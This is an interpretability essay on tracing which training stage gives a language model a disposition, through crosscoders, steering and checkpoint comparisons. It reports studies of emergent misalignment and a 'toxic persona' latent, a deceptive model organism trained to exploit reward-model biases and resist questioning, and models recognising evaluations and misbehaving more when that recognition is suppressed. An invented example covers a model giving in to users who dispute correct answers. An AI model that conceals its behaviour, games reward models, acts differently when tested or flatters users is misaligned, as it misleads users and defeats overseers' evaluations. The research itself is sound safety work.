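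A base-model SAE can reveal that a direction is reused if its dictionary includes the concept. If no latent matches, the direction may be new or the dictionary may be too small. Steering can show that the base model responds to a direction, but not whether later training strengthened that direction or reused it.

An extra test that takes little effort is to run a large amount of general text through the base model and read the passages whose activations have the largest component along the chat-only latent's direction. If many of these passages feature flatterers, the direction probably already existed in the base model. If the passages have nothing in common, it is more likely that later training created the concept, although the base model may have represented it along a different direction.

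### Tied crosscoders

In a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a change in how the model used existing concepts looked like two new concepts. A researcher fine-tuned two copies of the model on passages that stopped just before the word "blue" or "green". One copy learned the original colours, while the other learned the wrong colour half the time. A standard crosscoder then found two latents, each covering both colours. One looked exclusive to the first copy and the other to the second, but their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Both copies represented blue and green, and fine-tuning had changed only how strongly the two colours were associated. The cut-offs for "exclusive" were loose, at 0.3 and 0.7, so a stricter analysis might have classified these latents differently.

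The tied crosscoder, which the same researcher proposed, lets one concept be active at different times in the two models. Each concept $i$ has three activations: $f_i^{\text{shared}}$ for tokens where both models use it, and $f_i^{\text{base}}$ and $f_i^{\text{chat}}$ for tokens where only one does. The reconstructions are

$$\hat{a}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\right) d_i^{\text{base}} \qquad\quad \hat{a}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\right) d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

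In the earlier example of latent decoupling, both models represented apologising in dialogues, but only the base model represented it in letters and only the chat model in refusals. A tied crosscoder can describe this with a single group. The group's shared part is active on dialogues, its base part on letters and its chat part on refusals. An extra penalty weight, which the researcher set to 2, makes the crosscoder more likely to use the shared part wherever both models represent the concept.

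The researcher trained one with 16,384 groups on Gemma 2 2B and its chat model. The chat part of one group was active when the assistant refused a request, and the base part was active on refusals in question-and-answer text from the web. In another refusal group, the base part was active on legal and medical disclaimers. The chat model's refusals may therefore draw on several kinds of text the base model learned to write.

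The ratio of chat-part to shared-part activity roughly measures how new a concept's use is. For the first refusal group, it was about 0.2. In the researcher's experiments, the shared part was always active on more tokens than the chat part, so no concept looked entirely new. But the penalty favours the shared part, and the researcher suspected that a smaller weight might reveal some new concepts. A tied crosscoder is therefore only weak evidence that post-training created nothing new, though it works well for finding base-model uses of a chat concept.

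### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The best-known attempt to trace a disposition concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad advice becomes harmful more generally. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or incorrect advice.

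To find the latents that control misalignment, Wang and colleagues measured each latent's average activation on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the latents by how much this average rose after fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original chat model with each of these, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This left the ten latents with the strongest control over misalignment.

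The strongest latent, called the "toxic persona", ranked tenth by rise in activation. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and on jailbreaks in chat logs. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The latent separated jailbreaks that assign the model a persona from ordinary prompts with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

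An SAE trained on the base model already contained these ten directions, so fine-tuning didn't create them. The study shows that these existing directions are enough to produce the behaviour, but it can't rule out that fine-tuning also added new ones, because a base-model SAE could not have found them.

The ranking also doesn't separate strengthening from reuse, because either one raises a latent's average activation.

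Wang and colleagues also found a reason for training to make the toxic persona latent more active. When they steered the original model with this latent, its loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct-advice ones. Representing the speaker as a bad character helps the model predict bad advice, so training on bad advice favors this change even though the data contain no instructions to play such a character.

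When the training data mixed good and bad examples, the latent's activation rose noticeably with just 5% bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. These were separate training runs, but if successive checkpoints behave the same way, a latent could change well before the behaviour it drives appears. Dating the disposition from when the behaviour first appears would then put its origin too late.

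The result extended beyond supervised fine-tuning. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, as did o3-mini, a reasoning model, when reinforcement learning rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is only a number for each answer, so it can't describe a villain in detail. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training may be drawing on a representation the model already has.

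### Steering the model before fine-tuning

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open chat models with a better comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice about the same subject, so changes due to the subject should appear in both copies and cancel out.

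Vetter and colleagues then steered the well-behaved copies with about 30 latents per model, chosen for their meaning from those that had changed most. About a fifth of these latents produced misalignment. Steering with the strongest, a latent for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 random latents each from the same most-changed group. The average highest misalignment rate was between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random latents, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

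The size of a latent's change did not predict how well it worked for steering. Most of the latents that changed greatly concerned things like prompt structure or the layout of an assistant's answer. A researcher could therefore easily be wrong to attribute a disposition to a training stage because a suspicious latent rose sharply during it.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the concept's source in pretraining. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the latents that had worked, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency among the top results. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The ranking shows which documents activate a direction, but not which texts the model learned it from.

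Kassem and colleagues reached a similar result with Delta-Crosscoder. On Llama and Qwen models, steering the original model towards the main latent for emergent misalignment made it misbehave in ways it otherwise didn't. Steering the fine-tuned model away from the latent reduced misbehaviour, but the effect was smaller. In the model organism trained on bad medical advice, steering often led to risky financial suggestions, so the latent seems to represent something broader than bad medical advice. A second latent controlled refusal in both models.

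*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning relies on certain directions by removing them during training, since steering can't show this. Nadaf started from the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and had it process the same response twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description. He extracted four directions this way for each of four subjects. The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

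Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. In a separate experiment, adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment, which rose to 45.4% as the directions were added more strongly.

This is stronger evidence of reuse than steering alone, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked learning from that data altogether rather than just the behaviour's spread to other subjects. The result also comes from one model.

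Most of this evidence can't show whether the persona directions came from pretraining or from the original post-training. Wang, Vetter, Nadaf and their colleagues all steered models that had already been through post-training, and the original models in Kassem and colleagues' Llama experiments were also chat models. Their results suggest only that narrow fine-tuning didn't create the directions. Nadaf says the source of his directions remains open. Wang and colleagues' base-model SAE suggests they came from pretraining, but steering a base model would test whether its later layers can already turn the direction into the behaviour.

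### Machinery and disposition

Even if someone steered a true base model with a persona direction and it began recommending crimes, this would not show that the disposition came from pretraining.

For a model to behave badly without intervention, its earlier layers must activate the direction in response to an ordinary input, and its later layers must turn that activation into bad behaviour. Steering activates the direction artificially, so if bad behaviour follows, it shows only that the later layers can do their part. A disposition is a stable tendency across many inputs, so a model that never activates the direction on its own doesn't have one. Vetter and colleagues' well-behaved copies of Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 62% of the time with steering and never without it. Their later layers could produce misaligned answers, but those questions didn't show that the models were disposed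 to give them.

Even without fine-tuning, a base model activates such directions when it continues a villain's speech in a novel. This shows a disposition of a sort, but it is a disposition to match the text and would not normally be called misaligned. Fine-tuning seems to change the conditions under which the direction activates, so that a request for help with money now activates it too. The stage to look for is the one that changed those conditions.

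Pretraining is still part of the cause, because fine-tuning on bad advice might have had a much narrower effect on a model that had never learned to represent villains. A developer could intervene at either stage, and some evidence suggests that intervening during fine-tuning can help. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the data whose latents lay closest to toxic ones reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, a larger drop than removing a random half.

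The steering strength needed to produce the behavior also matters. Suppose the fine-tuned model activates a direction at 5 when it flatters someone. If steering the base model at 5 also makes it flatter, its later layers already respond to the direction about as readily as the fine-tuned model's. If the base model needs 25, fine-tuning probably changed those layers too, so the mechanism only partly predates fine-tuning. Steering each model at whatever strength produces the highest rate of flattery hides this difference.

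A failure to steer the base model is also inconclusive. The direction may have rotated during training, so that the researcher added the wrong vector. The base model may also not treat the prompt as a request to an assistant, which leaves no assistant reply for a flattery direction to change. Before treating a failure as evidence that later training created the direction, a researcher should check that a direction known to exist in the base model, such as one for French, can steer it in the same setup.

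### Comparisons between stages

None of these studies follows a disposition through ordinary post-training. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, by the independent researcher Hoffend, comes closer, using a released model with a planted behaviour. The model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with three sets of LoRA weights, one for each training stage. The first stage trained it on documents describing the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers in reinforcement learning. The second used DPO to teach it to exploit those biases, and the third trained it to resist questioning about them.

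Hoffend had earlier found 43 SAE latents that were more active on answers that concealed the behaviour than on answers that confessed it. He followed four of them through the stages, running the same answers through each version. The values are the average activation on concealing answers minus the average on confessing ones:

| Latent | After documents | After DPO | After training to resist questioning |
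|---|---|---|---|
| 33404, absent from the original model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock self-description | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634, changes sign | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the two deflection latents, 53054 and 6725, appear only after the model learns to resist questioning, and not from learning to exploit the biases. This is plausible, since only the last stage trained the model to deflect. But he chose these latents because they separated concealing from confessing answers in the organism as a whole. A latent that mattered only at an early stage would have been less likely to be selected, so the selection method could explain some of the late emergence.

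The models also only read these answers, so the values measure how each version represents concealment in text it is given. The disposition to conceal would show in how often each version conceals something when questioned. Hoffend acknowledges that the results are correlational and that he averaged activations over each answer before applying the SAE, whereas most work applies it to each token. Steering each version with the deflection latents and counting how often it conceals something would make the case much stronger.

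Latent 33404 was strongest after the first training stage, nearly vanished after the second and partly returned after the third. Comparing only the original and final models would have shown a modest increase but not the peak.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* follows ordinary training more closely, comparing the base model with checkpoints saved every fifth of an epoch (one pass through the training data) as well as with the finished models. It uses a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. Many of the top SFT-specific latents found at early checkpoints persisted to the end, which suggests that SFT makes its main changes early and then refines them. The exact overlap between checkpoints is uncertain because each crosscoder has its own dictionary of latents.

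*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which preference training with DPO strengthened a model's internal estimate of success for rewarded behaviours. The estimate rose along an axis that existed before DPO.

Developers have checkpoints that outsiders lack, and the system cards they publish with new models sometimes describe internal changes. In one case, covered in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, some of the model's latents were active on emails designed to trick it into blackmail, and seemed to represent the artificial nature of the test. Anthropic concluded that this internal recognition of evaluations "grew more salient during training". When the researchers suppressed the latents, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, although it remained at least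 as aligned as earlier Claude models.

"Grew more salient" suggests that the latents strengthened or were used more widely, and the suppression test links them to behaviour. But the conclusion refers to training as a whole and doesn't attribute the growth to a particular stage. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This finding describes the finished model, so it doesn't show which training stage produced the ability.

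### An invented case with four checkpoints

In a hypothetical case, a model too often abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it, and a researcher has the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint has a latent that is active when the model gives in, and also on flatterers in fiction. At each checkpoint, the researcher measures how often the model gives in, how often it gives in when the latent's direction is set to its strength in the final checkpoint, and the latent-scaling ratio relative to the final checkpoint.

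| Invented example | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in, without steering | 4% | 6% | 31% | 58% |
| Gives in, with the direction at its final strength | 40% | 46% | 55% | 58% |
| Gives in, with a random direction changed as much | 5% | 6% | 32% | 58% |
| Ratio on disputes | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Ratio on flatterers in fiction | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The base model already represents fictional flatterers almost as strongly as the final model does, and activating the direction makes it give in far more often. So the concept and much of the mechanism existed before post-training. But without this intervention, the direction is barely active in the base model during disputes, and the model rarely gives in. The direction's activity in disputes and the rate of giving in both change first during DPO and again during RL. Most likely, DPO made the existing direction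 active in disputes and RL extended this change.

Steering the base model raises the rate to only 40%, 18 points short of 58%. Something else that training changed must account for the difference, perhaps in the later layers or along other directions.

If the ratio for fiction had started near zero, and steering the base model with the direction had no more effect than steering it with a random direction, the researcher would suspect that a later stage created the direction. If the ratio on disputes had been about 0.5 in the base model, with the direction weakly active on nearly every dispute, the strengthening of an existing direction would be a better explanation.

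Measuring fiction and disputes together would have hidden the answer. The combined ratio is an average of the two, weighted by the squared activation of the latent in each kind of text. If disputes have 80% of the weight, the base model's combined ratio is

$$0.8 \times 0.08 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.244$$

A researcher using a cut-off of 0.3 would call the latent chat-specific and might conclude that post-training had created it.

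The table shows when the change appeared but doesn't prove that DPO was necessary. To test that, the developer could run the same RL directly from the SFT checkpoint. If the model still ended up giving in 58% of the time, RL could produce the change without DPO. The developer could also repeat DPO without the examples in which the preferred answer gives in. If the rate stayed near 6%, those examples would be the likely cause.

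### What can hide an origin

An early checkpoint may appear to lack a disposition because the test text lacks the trigger. Suppose a concept occurs in one web document in a million, and the researcher uses 200,000 web documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 200 million tokens. The chance that none of these documents contains the concept is about 82%. The base model's ratio would then come only from chat text, and a concept the base model already had would look new. As with the sleeper agents, the text must include the conditions that activate the behaviour.

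A dictionary can also miss a direction that lies in its reconstruction error. Latent scaling on whole activations avoids part of this problem, but only for a latent that some dictionary has already found. Otherwise, the researcher could compute a direction from average activations, as Galichin and colleagues did for refusal. Here the averages would come from prompts where the final model misbehaves and similar prompts where it doesn't, and the researcher could then trace the direction back through the checkpoints.

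Drift in a concept's direction makes an old concept look new. If the direction turns by 60 degrees between two checkpoints without losing strength, the earlier checkpoint's component along the final direction is half as large as the later one's, and the ratio falls to 0.5. Measuring several concepts that the earlier checkpoint must already have had, such as French or closing parentheses, helps reveal drift. If their ratios fall by the same amount, the whole space has probably rotated.

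Checkpoints may also split the same text into different tokens, for example when post-training adds template tokens. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* notes that the different tokens alone can activate different latents, and aligns the tokens before comparing checkpoints. It also measures changes against the noise between training runs. A latent that appears at DPO in one run but not in a second run with a different random seed would be weak evidence about DPO in general.

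Missing checkpoints are harder to work around. The series of checkpoints may need to start before the released base model, since a disposition could come from assistant data in midtraining.

Weights offer a partial cross-check that needs neither test text nor a dictionary. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) subtracts a trusted base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned checkpoint, which gives an update $\Delta W$. It measures the similarity of two updates $i$ and $j$ by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results over all the weight matrices $m$:

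$$K(i,j) = \sum_m \left\langle \Delta W_{i,m},\ \Delta W_{j,m} \right\rangle$$

The references are weight updates from runs that each trained a single behaviour, such as harmful compliance or refusal. A researcher could apply the same measure to the update from each training stage and see which is closest to the reference for flattery. This requires knowing which behaviour to look for and training a model to show it. It also requires the weights from before and after each stage, so it doesn't work when the developer has kept them private.
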